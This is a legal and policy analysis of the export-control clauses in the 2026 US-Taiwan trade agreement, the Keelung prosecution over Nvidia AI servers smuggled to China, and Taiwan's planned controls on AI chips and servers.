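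### Diversion and criminal enforcement

Paragraph 2 is the most concrete of the six. It requires Taiwan to issue "additional regulatory measures" to prevent the diversion of advanced semiconductors and related equipment, machine tools, advanced computing items and other critical technologies. Because the measures must be additional, Taiwan cannot argue that its present rules are enough. AI chips and AI servers clearly belong in these categories, although the paragraph sets no performance threshold. Taiwan could choose its own definition of an advanced chip, but a definition that differed much from the American threshold would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 3.

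The forbidden destinations are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the "covered nations" of 10 U.S.C. § 4872, a US statute that restricts the Pentagon's trade in sensitive materials. Taiwan's own list of restricted regions omits Russia and covers mainland China only for wafer-making equipment. The ministry can add Russia and widen the coverage of China by issuing a notice.

The law professor Ching-Fu Lin argues in *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (2026) that "diversion" also covers goods that reach China through a third country. This seems right, because a ban on declared exports to China would do little to stop a server from reaching China if its papers list a buyer in Southeast Asia. Taiwan would also need a way to check where such goods end up.

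A system of fines might satisfy paragraph 2, which does not require prison sentences. Paragraph 4 requires Taiwan to establish effective mechanisms for both administrative and criminal action against export-control violations and smuggling. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act already provides for both kinds of penalty, so on a narrow reading Taiwan met this duty before it signed the deal.

The word "effective" is a problem for that reading, because in mid-2026 the criminal penalty did not apply to a trader who sent Nvidia servers to China. According to Bloomberg's June report in the Taipei Times, officials were considering stricter controls because they wanted more legal tools against the diversion of such hardware. A wider notice would be enough to give them one, and the five-year maximum sentence could stay, since paragraph 4 sets no minimum.

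### Catch-all controls and intangible technology

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts export controls into those based on lists, end users, end uses and services. List-based controls are the easiest to apply, but they miss new products and ordinary goods with dangerous uses. In *歐盟「第 4 屆出口管制治理對話」* (2025), a report on an EU-funded conference in Brussels, the Taiwanese officials 柯 and 陳 described catch-all controls as a way to stop exports that evade the lists but still help weapons spread.

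Taiwan's existing catch-all control also focuses on weapons proliferation, so it may not cover an AI server for a Chinese surveillance agency or a conventional army unit. Paragraph 5 requires Taiwan to start the reforms needed for a catch-all control that serves national security more generally.

The same paragraph covers intangible technology, such as chip designs sent by email, software that a customer downloads, or advice from a visiting engineer. None of this passes through customs, and Lin calls such transfers a long-standing weak link in Taiwan's controls. The United States had raised the issue well before the trade talks. In May 2024, 白, 陳 and colleagues attended a US-funded workshop in Seoul on intangible transfers and catch-all controls.

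Paragraph 5 is also the hardest for Taiwan's government to carry out alone. The ministry sets out the current catch-all control by notice and might be able to widen it the same way. Controls on emails and advice would more likely require the legislature, where the opposition holds a majority, to amend the Foreign Trade Act. However, Taiwan must only "initiate" the reforms, so the cabinet would arguably meet the duty by sending the legislature a bill, even if it never passed.

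### Organisations on American lists

Paragraph 6 concerns Taiwanese dealings with people and organisations on three American lists. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List. The Treasury keeps the Specially Designated Nationals list, whose members' assets the United States freezes, and a consolidated list of targets under narrower sanctions.

The wording of paragraph 6 is much weaker than that of paragraphs 1 and 3. Under "shall align", Taiwan can be in breach just because its rules differ from the American ones. Under paragraph 6, it must "cooperate and regularly consult" with the United States "with a view to" restricting the transactions. Taiwan would breach that duty if it refused to consult, but not if it consulted and then declined to restrict a particular company.

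Taiwan therefore doesn't have to copy the American lists into its own. A Taiwan-based researcher urged it not to do so automatically, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), and proposed that it close gaps in its own controls by reviewing the organisations Washington listed before 2022. This would fit paragraph 6 well. Whether it would satisfy paragraph 1 is less clear, because a listing on the Entity List is itself an American export control in force. But a broad reading of paragraph 1 would make the softer wording of paragraph 6 almost pointless, which is a reason to think the drafters did not intend that reading.

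### Chinese technology and research ties

Paragraphs 7 to 9 go beyond exports. Taiwan must phase out technology from "countries of concern" in its critical digital infrastructure, which includes mobile networks, subsea cables, cloud systems, data centres and port cranes. It must not host satellite ground stations for those countries' authorities. It must also protect research from leaks and avoid science and technology agreements with those authorities, especially on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

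These duties set strict requirements for results but define their scope loosely. The phase-out has no end date, and Article 1.2 does not define "countries of concern". Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* reads the research clause as a ban on agreements with China, which is surely the main target. The clause refers to agreements with foreign authorities, so it doesn't on its face forbid a Taiwanese scientist to write a paper with a Chinese one.

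### How the United States can press for compliance

The agreement has no court or arbitration panel to decide whether Taiwan's rules are aligned. Under Article 7.4, a side that believes the other has not complied may review the terms and take action under its own law. It should seek consultations first, but only "when practicable". Each side therefore judges the other's compliance, and in practice the side with more leverage will determine what vague words such as "align" and "effective" mean.

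Taiwan formally has the same right. It could, for example, respond to an American breach by withholding its tariff cuts. But Taiwan depends on the American market, and Article 7.4 leaves the United States free to raise tariffs on Taiwanese goods.

Article 5.4 gives the United States more precise ways to reward or punish Taiwan. When the United States considers tariff exceptions under paragraph 8, it will weigh the "adequacy" of Taiwan's actions on economic and national security, as well as Taiwan's implementation of the security section. This test is wider than compliance, so the United States could find Taiwan's actions inadequate even if Taiwan carried out every paragraph of Article 5.2. The section also contains other demands, including a defence budget above three percent of GDP, so good performance on export controls would not guarantee favourable treatment.

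One example of favourable treatment is the set of caps on Section 232 tariffs for car parts and timber, which lower the rate from 25 to 15 percent, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. Manufacturing Dive reports that the United States applied the caps retroactively from 1 May 2026, but does not report that they were conditional on export controls. Paragraph 8 would allow Washington to attach that condition to future concessions, including those on chips.

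Paragraph 9 offers a different kind of reward. If Washington decides that Taiwan is cooperating on shared security issues, it may take this into account in its own export controls and investment reviews. This could benefit Taiwanese firms that need American licences or want to buy American companies. But the paragraph uses the word "may", so Taiwan could not demand anything in return for cooperating.

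Two further provisions, Articles 4.3 and 5.4(6), concern Taiwan's dealings with China. Under them, the United States may terminate the agreement and "reimpose the applicable reciprocal tariff rate" if Taiwan enters into a digital trade agreement, or a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement, with a covered nation. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the United States would have to use another law, such as Section 301, to reimpose the tariff.

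The two provisions do not affect the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement, which Taiwan and China signed in 2010, because they cover only new agreements. Commentators disagree about whether the clause would affect Taiwan's and China's plans to join the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a regional trade pact. The Global Taiwan Institute thinks it would. Lin replies that Article 5.4(6) refers to bilateral agreements, and this is the better reading for a pact with many members.

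Finally, the United States could leave the agreement under Article 7.6 on six months' notice, even without a breach. This would be a clumsy way to enforce Article 5.2 because American exporters would lose their improved access to Taiwan's market, whereas an unfavourable decision on a tariff exception would harm them very little.

### What is particular to Taiwan

Several of Taiwan's commitments in Article 5.2 follow almost word for word those in the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* that the United States and Malaysia (2025) signed on 26 October 2025, less than four months before Taiwan's agreement. Lin's claim that Article 5.2 drives regulatory convergence in a way that "has no parallel in any trade agreement Washington has concluded" is therefore only partly true. The table compares the main text of the two agreements.

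| Subject | Taiwan | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Align with controls in force | Align with "all unilateral export controls in force" |
| Backfilling | Ensure that controls are not backfilled or undermined | Ensure that Malaysian companies do not backfill or undermine controls |
| Organisations on US lists | Cooperate and regularly consult with a view to restricting dealings | Cooperate with a view to restricting dealings |
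| Foreign direct product rule | Align with it | Not mentioned |
| Rules against diversion of chips and computing items | Required, for covered nations | Not mentioned |
| Criminal enforcement of export controls | Required | Not mentioned |
| Catch-all controls and intangible technology | Begin legal reforms | Not mentioned |
| Investment screening | Maintain it for inbound and outbound investment | "Explore" it for inbound investment |

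Malaysia's general duty to align is, if anything, worded more broadly than Taiwan's, since it covers "all unilateral" American controls. Malaysia acts "through its domestic regulatory process", a phrase missing from Taiwan's first paragraph, but Taiwan would also have to change its rules through a domestic process.

Taiwan's agreement is unusually detailed. Malaysia promises to follow American controls but can choose how to do so. Taiwan makes the same promise and also accepts a list of changes that Washington wants: which technologies to protect, which American rule to follow, what kind of enforcement to provide and which legal gaps to close. Most of these changes address real weaknesses in Taiwan's law. The list makes non-compliance much easier to prove. If Taiwan still had no broader catch-all control in 2029, American officials could point to paragraph 5, whereas a complaint against Malaysia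 would depend on how "align" is interpreted.

Malaysia also obtained more protection than Taiwan in other parts of its agreement. Washington may end the agreement over a Malaysian trade deal with a third country only if that deal would jeopardise essential American interests and consultations have failed. The Malaysian text also affirms each side's rights under World Trade Organization agreements to protect its security and pursue other public policy goals. The final provisions of Taiwan's agreement contain no such article. Other partners appear to have accepted export-control commitments too, though Thompson Hine's summary of the Cambodian agreement, *U.S. Cambodia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement* (2025), mentions export controls only as part of a general promise to cooperate on economic security.

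The obvious explanation for the difference is Taiwan's position in chip production. According to BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Vice Premier Cheng said the day after the signing that USTR had acknowledged this. Cheng said Taiwan's agreement was not comparable to the others because of Taiwan's unique place in the technology supply chain.

### Does the clause hand Taiwan's export policy to Washington?

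The argument that Article 5.2 limits Taiwan's control over its own export policy starts with the duty to align. BIS writes and revises American controls under American law and for American reasons, and nothing in Article 5.2 requires it to consult Taiwan first. If Taiwan must follow the controls in force, a new American rule can oblige it to change its own controls, even though Taiwanese voters have no say in that rule. The United States also judges whether Taiwan has done enough, and no paragraph requires the United States to align with a Taiwanese control.

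Article 5.1 partly supports this objection. When the United States restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons and notifies Taiwan, Taiwan must regulate the same imports with "equivalent restrictive effect". Lin writes that, in practice, Washington's unilateral decisions trigger this obligation. However, Article 5.1 also says that Taiwan acts in accordance with its own law and that the two sides agree on which territory the measure covers. Taiwan could refuse to agree, though this might count against it under Article 5.4.

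Taiwan still makes and enforces its own rules. A new American control would become Taiwanese law only if the ministry issued a notice or the legislature passed an amendment. Taiwanese officials would then decide on permits, and Taiwanese prosecutors and judges would handle any cases.

Article 3.9, on forced labour, strengthens this reply. It requires Taiwan to "recognize determinations" by the United States about particular companies and to presumptively ban their goods. The drafters could have similarly required Taiwan to accept American decisions about firms on the Entity List, but they asked only for cooperation and consultation.

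Taiwan also had less freedom before the agreement than the objection assumes. The US foreign direct product rule already limited which advanced chips TSMC could sell to China. The Diplomat (2025) noted that the company faced potential American penalties of US$1 billion or more, and that Taiwan wanted to take on part of the enforcement. Lin argues that this arrangement relied too heavily on one company's compliance with American law, and that the agreement begins to replace it with one in which both governments are responsible. On this view, Taiwan gains some influence because its officials would take part in decisions that Washington and TSMC's lawyers used to make between them.

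That argument works for exports that American law already controlled, which include most advanced chips, but it doesn't resolve the concern about enforcement. Until now, Taiwan could leave Washington to pursue violations of American rules and decline to treat them as crimes under its own law. Under paragraphs 2 and 4, it would have to spend police time on them and accept any resulting retaliation from Beijing.

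The text therefore makes US export rules the standard for judging Taiwan's export policy, without transferring control of that policy to Washington. Taiwan keeps a real choice over its methods, its penalties and which companies to name. It has much less choice over which advanced chips and servers to control, because Washington could easily see a gap between the two sets of rules and respond through the tariff on Taiwan's most valuable exports. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, the Kuomintang's criticism of the agreement in February concerned food safety and harm to Taiwanese industries such as cars and farming. The legislature has yet to review the security section, including the reforms in paragraph 5 that may need its approval.

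## The AI server smuggling cases in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people over the sale of AI servers to China. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and two employees of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors say the group used false paperwork to obtain 130 servers and sent 74 of them to China before customs officers stopped the other 56.

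The investigation became public in May, three months after the US and Taiwan signed the trade agreement and five months before Kung announced the new controls. Smuggling is therefore a second possible explanation for those controls.

### How the servers reached China

The servers contained Nvidia's B300, a processor for training large AI models. US rules bar its export to China without a licence, and Nvidia also restricts who may buy such servers. According to a Central News Agency report by 王 (2026), *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, a buyer must be on Nvidia's list of approved customers and may not resell the servers. Orders of eight or more also require an inspection of the site where they will run.

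Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese firm, set out to evade these rules for profit. In February 2025 it took control of a company in Japan to use as an intermediary. After gaining approved status and finding a customer, it planned the exports with others in July 2025. The paperwork gave the location of the 130 servers as a data centre run by Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese telecommunications company. The defendants allegedly knew that the site had too little power and bandwidth for that many servers.

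Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, emailed senior colleagues that the inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order, after which Super Micro agreed to the sale. They also accuse Chang of concealing that Flying Tiger was short of funds and that the money came from a Chinese company.

AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The export declarations for the 56 servers that never left Taiwan listed Japan as their destination. 商傳媒 reported that customs officers stopped them after noticing irregularities.

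Prosecutors put the profit on the 74 servers at US$21.2 million (about NT$675 million), or roughly NT$9 million per server, which is three times the maximum fine under the Foreign Trade Act. A second Super Micro employee allegedly joined for the money and hinted to a colleague handling the order that the servers' real destination was no secret. The colleague allegedly agreed to share the proceeds.

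### From a drugs inquiry to the indictment

The case seems to have started by accident. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* traces it to a coast guard drug investigation. 商傳媒 describes it as a separate Taiwanese inquiry that followed an American prosecution in March. Both accounts could be true, since the American case may have made investigators more alert to what the coast guard had found. Neither account suggests that the trade agreement prompted the inquiry.

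The first detentions came in May. On 29 June investigators searched Super Micro's Asia-Pacific headquarters in New Taipei, along with Chief Telecom and Albatron, a publicly traded distributor. They questioned six people and asked a court to detain three of them, according to another Central News Agency report by 王 (2026), *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*. On 24 July they searched Chang's office and home. The court approved Chang's detention, bringing the number in custody to seven, TechNews reported four days later.

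During the same weeks, Nvidia removed more than half of its approved Asian buyers after drawing up a new list meant to keep chips from reaching China through other countries, according to *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026).

The man investigators believe ran Flying Tiger was still wanted at the time of the indictment and is not among the nine defendants, according to 葉 (2026), *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*. He allegedly completed the resale of all 74 servers.

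### What prosecutors charged, and what they could not

Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and document forgery. The ninth is charged only over money that allegedly went missing from Albatron, according to Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. Prosecutors accuse three people in that part of the case: Albatron's general manager, the head of another company, and one of the Super Micro employees. They say the three took about NT$39 million from the distributor, and charged them under the Securities and Exchange Act, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人*.

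Prosecutors asked the court to sentence four defendants, including Chang, to the maximum of five years in prison. They asked for leniency for the Albatron manager and the other company head, who had confessed and cooperated.

Exporting the servers to China was illegal mainly under American law, as 商傳媒 noted after the indictment, so prosecutors had to charge the group with the deception that made the shipments possible. None of these charges is for sending AI chips to China, although the prosecutors' statement accused the group of "illegally exporting high-end servers".

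Breach of trust is the more awkward of the two main charges because it makes Taiwan's criminal case against chip smuggling rely on American companies' sales rules. The offense punishes people who manage someone else's affairs and betray that duty for gain, so the immediate victims are the deceived companies. The charge fits this case because Nvidia and Super Micro had strict rules and their own employees allegedly helped to break them. Prosecutors said the employees knew those rules well, 商傳媒 reported. If Flying Tiger had bought the same servers without inside help, or from a reseller with no such rules, prosecutors would have found the charge much harder to bring.

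This reliance has already caused a difficulty. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave sworn testimony in a closed-door interview with the US House of Representatives on 2 December. He could not say exactly why Taiwanese prosecutors had charged Chang, and said that Nvidia's internal investigation had found no wrongdoing by the manager, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA法務長國會作證 稱不解台灣檢方為何起訴涉走私案員工* (2026). His testimony weakens the claim that Chang betrayed Nvidia and would be very useful to the defence. But the court need not accept Nvidia's view, and the company has an obvious interest in clearing its staff. Prosecutors also have the email about the inspection, and Super Micro's position is different.

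An export offence would avoid this problem, because it would not matter whether Nvidia felt deceived.

### If AI servers had been on the controlled-goods list

Adding AI servers to the controlled-goods list would not have been enough for prosecutors to charge that offence, because the ministry would also have had to restrict them specifically for mainland China. The table shows both possibilities for the 130 servers.

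| Servers | Route | If AI servers were only on the list | If they were also restricted for mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Directly to mainland China | Fine under Article 27-2 | Crime under Article 27 |
| 50 | Through Indonesia | Fine under Article 27-2 | Probably a crime, if prosecutors proved that China was the real destination |
| 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Fine under Article 27-2 | Probably a crime, on the same condition |
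| 56 | Declared for Japan, stopped by customs | Customs could have held them for lack of a permit | Less certain, because the export never took place |

Only 16 of the 74 servers went directly to China. For the rest, prosecutors would still have needed evidence that the exporters knew where the machines would end up. They appear to have such evidence, since they say a Chinese company supplied the money. A smuggler who used a more convincing buyer in a third country could be difficult to convict.

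The maximum sentence would have been five years, the same term prosecutors are seeking for Chang under the present charges. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that the October plan also relies on that penalty, and predicts that the plan will make smugglers easier to charge.

All the defendants are individuals, and Super Micro says it is not a target of the investigation. If the export had been a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, the bigger change would have been for the defendants' employers, which could have faced penalties too. Even a one-month trade suspension would worry a server maker far more than an NT$3 million fine.

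Customs officers stopped the last 56 servers because something looked wrong. A missing permit would have been a simpler reason to stop them, provided the exporter had described the goods honestly.

### The replies and the state of the case

Nvidia said in August that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations quickly. Super Micro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of two former employees. It has dismissed the employees involved, and its internal investigation cleared its current senior executives, according to 商傳媒. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier publicly criticised Super Micro's compliance programme.

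Chang has not confessed, as far as the prosecutors' account shows. They called Chang's answers evasive, and cited a poor attitude when they asked for the maximum sentence.

In November, foreign media reported that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help with the case. According to 三立新聞網, the Keelung prosecutors replied that they knew nothing about it. Even if Nvidia did make the request, that does not show that any official tried to influence the prosecution. No verdict had emerged by early December.

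### The American case and other Taiwanese investigations

In March, American prosecutors accused Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, of a much larger scheme, diverting US$2.5 billion of controlled AI servers to China from 2024 onwards. Both cases involve the same manufacturer and type of product, but press reports of the Keelung indictment do not describe Liaw as part of the Taiwanese scheme. The cases also differ in law. The United States treats a wilful breach of its export controls as a crime, so American prosecutors do not need to show that anyone cheated an employer.

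Less is known about the other Taiwanese cases. The Ministry of Economic Affairs said on 6 December that several cases of servers diverted through third countries were under judicial investigation, but it gave no details. Some of them may stem from the Keelung inquiry. The ministry's statement is evidence that officials see a wider problem, but its size is hard to judge until prosecutors name the suspects or the companies.

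### Nvidia's December filing

In a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 4 December, Nvidia said that it could not file its quarterly report on time and was re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan to check that they complied with US rules. According to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), the notice also disclosed that Nvidia's board had begun an investigation on 8 November into Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and into whether anyone had broken export-control rules.

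Bramwell (2026) reported in *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report, Discloses Probe of Former Executive’s Supermicro Ties* that the board's inquiry also extends to a former Nvidia executive's ties to Super Micro. Nvidia found that senior managers had not disclosed relationships as its conflict-of-interest policy required, and that staff had not escalated hotline complaints. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, quotes the notice's statement that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone".

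These weaknesses concern financial reporting and do not prove that Nvidia's export checks failed. Nvidia says they did not cause any misstatement in its past accounts. But they make it harder to rely on the internal investigation that cleared Chang, especially because on 3 December, the day after Teter testified, Nvidia withdrew its earlier conclusions about its controls.

The Taiwan review could involve a lot of trade, since customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for US$30.3 billion, or about 26%, of Nvidia's US$115.8 billion revenue in the quarter. Nvidia has not disclosed how much of that it is re-examining, and reports of the filing do not link the shipments to the 130 servers in Keelung.

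The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. Two companies named in the coverage responded in stock exchange filings. Asus said its server business and deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal said its operations were normal, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026). As reported, neither company directly denied that Nvidia had made such a request, and a company could hold back some orders and still describe its operations as normal.

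Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1 percent on Monday 7 December, the first trading day after the filing, as investors reacted to doubts about the legality of some shipments. Suppliers that nobody had accused of smuggling, such as Unimicron and King Yuan Electronics, dropped by more than 9 percent during the session, according to Morningstar's *Taiwan Stocks Fall After Nvidia Says Re-Evaluating Shipments* (2026).

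### The ministry's statement of 6 December

The Ministry of Economic Affairs responded on the Sunday between the filing and the fall in share prices. It said it was working with US authorities to investigate high-end AI servers that may have gone to China illegally through third countries, and helping prosecutors with the cases (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). The ministry had also held 18 sessions during the year to remind companies to follow Taiwanese and foreign export rules and to check their customers.

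In the same statement, the ministry said it was studying wider controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods and discussing them with companies. It cited the trade agreement and the Foreign Trade Act as the basis for this work. The ministry was therefore still planning the wider controls in early December, more than three months after the indictment.

### Smuggling as a reason for the new controls

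Two news reports support the view that smuggling pushed Taiwan to act. In June, between the first detentions and the raid on Super Micro, Bloomberg reported that officials wanted more legal tools against the diversion of AI hardware. This is the clearest evidence that officials had a practical reason of their own. Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal* also describes the December review in the context of the Nvidia affair and growing scrutiny of smuggling, but it quotes no official saying that these led to the review.

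The cases also help to explain the timing. Taiwan had no treaty deadline to meet in October, because the agreement was not in force, but the Keelung investigation had just exposed the gap in the law publicly and in a way that was easy to understand. By December, Taiwanese companies also had a commercial reason to want clearer rules, because server makers could lose orders or face further American restrictions if Nvidia or Washington came to see Taiwan as a smuggling route. Since 19 November, the United States had already required licences for advanced chips going to several other countries, including Indonesia, through which most of the 74 servers had travelled.

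However, officials who explained the controls on the record cited the agreement. In October, Kung said that some Taiwanese controls would correspond to American ones because of commitments Taiwan had made in the agreement. The ministry cited the agreement again in December, in a statement mostly about smuggling. No named official has publicly attributed the controls to the smuggling cases instead of the agreement.

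The Keelung case can only partly explain Taiwan's controls, because Taiwan had agreed in February to rules against diversion and to criminal enforcement, before its first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers. The American negotiators presumably asked for those commitments because they believed chips were being diverted to China, so smuggling may have influenced the controls through the trade agreement as well as through the Keelung case.

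The final rules should make it easier to separate the two influences. The Keelung case gives Taiwan a reason to control AI chips and servers, check buyers in third countries and make diversion to China a crime. It gives Taiwan no particular reason to add machine tools, extend its restrictions to Russia or follow the American foreign direct product rule, all of which Article 5.2 calls for. The ministry's reference in December to "other high-tech goods" suggests that it is already considering more than the smuggling cases alone would require.

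## The October 2026 plan to control AI chips and servers

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Taiwanese officials were considering controls on AI chips, and Kung confirmed the plan in October. On 8 December the Ministry of Economic Affairs was still studying the details and had apparently not published a draft or final notice. Taiwan's law on AI chips is therefore the same as it was before the first arrests in May.

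### The June report

The controls Bloomberg described, in the report carried by the Taipei Times, would apply to every customer in China. Officials would no longer need to show that the buyer was a blacklisted company such as Huawei, but they would still need to show that the goods were going to China.

Bloomberg's sources said the idea was part of "ongoing trade talks" with the United States, four months after the two sides signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. One source said Taiwan had agreed to "directionally follow the US approach" and would probably restrict chips above a certain processing power. But Taiwan had not fully decided how far to go, and senior officials on both sides still had to review the details and approve what Bloomberg called a "potential deal". The signed agreement thus committed Taiwan to act against diversion, while later talks were to settle which chips it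 would control. Neither government has announced an outcome.

Taiwanese leaders were uneasy about restricting the industry that had made their stock market so large. Bloomberg pointed to the press release on the May detentions, which did not mention Japan, the alleged transit country, or the suspicion that at least one batch of servers had already reached Hong Kong. The authorities may have omitted these details to avoid attention or to protect an open investigation.

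In other ways Lai's government had become more willing to use the courts to protect the chip industry. In April a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data. Such cases are politically easier than export controls, which limit what Taiwanese companies can sell, because they protect a Taiwanese company's secrets.

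In its reply on 9 June, the ministry confirmed the talks with Washington about advanced chips but did not confirm the plan to cover all Chinese customers, according to the Central News Agency text carried by Newtalk.

Kung went further on 17 June, when a legislator called for tighter controls because of the suspicions about Super Micro. He told the legislature's Economics Committee that the ministry had started amending the relevant laws and would deal with the matter as soon as possible, TechNews reported. He said the work also involved the national security agencies, the National Science and Technology Council and the Ministry of Finance, so the ministries had to discuss it before the government could settle the rules.

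### What Kung said in October

Bloomberg interviewed Kung on 12 October and published the story on 16 October. Kung confirmed that Taiwan planned to put AI servers and advanced chips on the controlled-goods list, and that sending restricted AI hardware to China would then be a crime. He would not say when the measures would start, according to Nieuws.nl's *Taiwan beperkt export AI-chips naar China* (2026), a Dutch version of the Bloomberg story.

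Kung also said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones" because Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in the trade agreement, in the English wording quoted by Tom's Hardware. This explains why those measures will match American ones, but not why Taiwan wants to control AI chips. A government that had decided to stop smuggling for its own reasons could have said the same thing.

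The word "some" can also be read in two ways. In English it describes the measures, so Taiwan might copy some American measures and not others. In the Chinese version printed by 自由時報, it describes the goods, so Taiwan would match the United States on certain products and could set its own rules for the rest. The newspaper was retelling Bloomberg's story, so its sentence may be a translation back into Chinese, not Kung's original words. On either reading, Kung did not promise to copy the American rules in full, and he did not rule out other motives, such as the risk of chip smuggling, which Bloomberg's sources cited.

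### How the listing would create a crime

Putting AI chips and servers on the controlled-goods list would, alone, make unlicensed shipments to mainland China punishable only by a fine. To make such shipments a crime, the ministry would also have to restrict these products specifically for mainland China. Kung spoke of criminal liability, so the ministry presumably intends to do both.

Violators would then face the Foreign Trade Act's existing penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine of up to about US$92,500, or both. The ministry can apply this penalty to new goods without a vote. The table shows which other changes it could make without one, judging by its powers under the Act.

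| Possible change | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Add AI chips and servers to the controlled-goods list | The ministry, by notice |
| Restrict them for mainland China, so that exporting them without a permit is a crime | The ministry, by notice |
| Make Hong Kong, Macau or Russia a restricted region | The ministry, by notice |
| Raise the maximum sentence or fine | The legislature |
| Control technical advice and chip designs sent by email | Probably the legislature |
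| Control the sale of a server inside Taiwan, before anyone exports it | Probably the legislature |

In June Kung had spoken of amending laws, which could mean the Act itself or only the ministry's rules under it. Amending the Act would require the approval of the legislature, which the opposition parties control. According to the financial news site 鉅亨網, the ministry's December statement cited its authorisation under the Act as well as the trade agreement. This suggests that the ministry intends to use its own powers for at least part of the plan.

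Only the Act gives the ministry legal power. The trade agreement is not in force, so no one in Taiwan can be punished under it. The ministry could therefore issue the notice while the tariff dispute continues, and keep the controls even if the agreement never took effect.

The offence would be exporting without a permit, so the new rule's strictness depends heavily on which exports the ministry approves. It could approve any sale that BIS has already licensed, or it could refuse every application for China, which would block even the sales of Nvidia's H200 that Washington now licenses. Kung has not said which policy Taiwan will follow.

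Requiring a permit for exports would also leave the smugglers' purchase of servers within Taiwan unchecked. In July the legislature's legal bureau, which advises legislators on draft laws, argued that controls on strategic goods should apply earlier to stop exporters from sending them through other countries. 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of *The Epoch Times*, reported the proposal in *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026). In the Keelung case, an export permit would have mattered only when the machines were about to leave the country, whereas a check on the first sale might have exposed the false data-centre address months earlier. But such a check would burden Taiwanese companies that buy servers for their own use.

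### What the ministry said in November and December

In November, Chuang reported a plan to align with the American foreign direct product rule. That plan could go further than the listing Kung had described, but the ministry has not said how much of the rule's scope it wants to adopt.

In a statement on 6 December, the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips" but gave no details, and it did not answer AFP's questions, according to the AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News.

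This was more cautious than Kung's language in October, when he spoke of a plan to list specific products. It seems more likely that the government has agreed on controls in principle but not settled the details than that it is retreating. Nobody in the government has withdrawn Kung's statement, and the ministry is still consulting companies, which gives it a reason not to announce a threshold.

Kung spoke again on 8 December after meeting business leaders. 三立新聞網 reported that he described three stages of enforcement: guidance before a shipment, inspection during it and liability afterwards. Kung promised to punish illegal transshipment strictly under the law, but the third stage is the weakest because, until the ministry issues its notice, prosecutors will have to keep using charges such as forgery and breach of trust. He also referred to the American ban on transshipment as the clearer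 rule at present, which suggests that Taiwan had not yet issued its own.

The next table separates what officials have said from what Bloomberg's unnamed sources said.

| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which goods? | AI servers and advanced chips, with other high-tech goods under study | AI chips, and servers that contain them |
| What technical threshold? | Not announced | Probably processing power, as in the American rules |
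| Which buyers in China? | Not specified | All of them |
| What penalty? | Criminal liability under the Foreign Trade Act | The same |
| When does it start? | Not announced | Not reported |

The threshold is the most important gap. If the ministry set it too low, companies would need permits for ordinary computers with fairly powerful graphics chips. If it were too high, smugglers could switch to slightly weaker chips and buy more of them. The ministry also has to decide how to treat servers. It could control any server that contains a controlled chip, or apply the threshold to the combined power of all the chips inside, which would also cover servers built from many weaker chips.

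The ministry proposed its last additions to the list in November 2025, and they took effect about three months later. At the same speed, a draft published in January 2027 would lead to new controls around April. The ministry could act much faster, as it did against South Africa in 2025, but companies would probably object to such short notice for a product they export in very large quantities.

### The cost to Taiwanese companies

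Industry insiders told Taiwan's *United Daily News* in June that the ban "is bound to increase corporate compliance costs", a remark that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* repeated in *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026). The insiders are surely right, but the size of the increase depends on how the ministry writes the notice.

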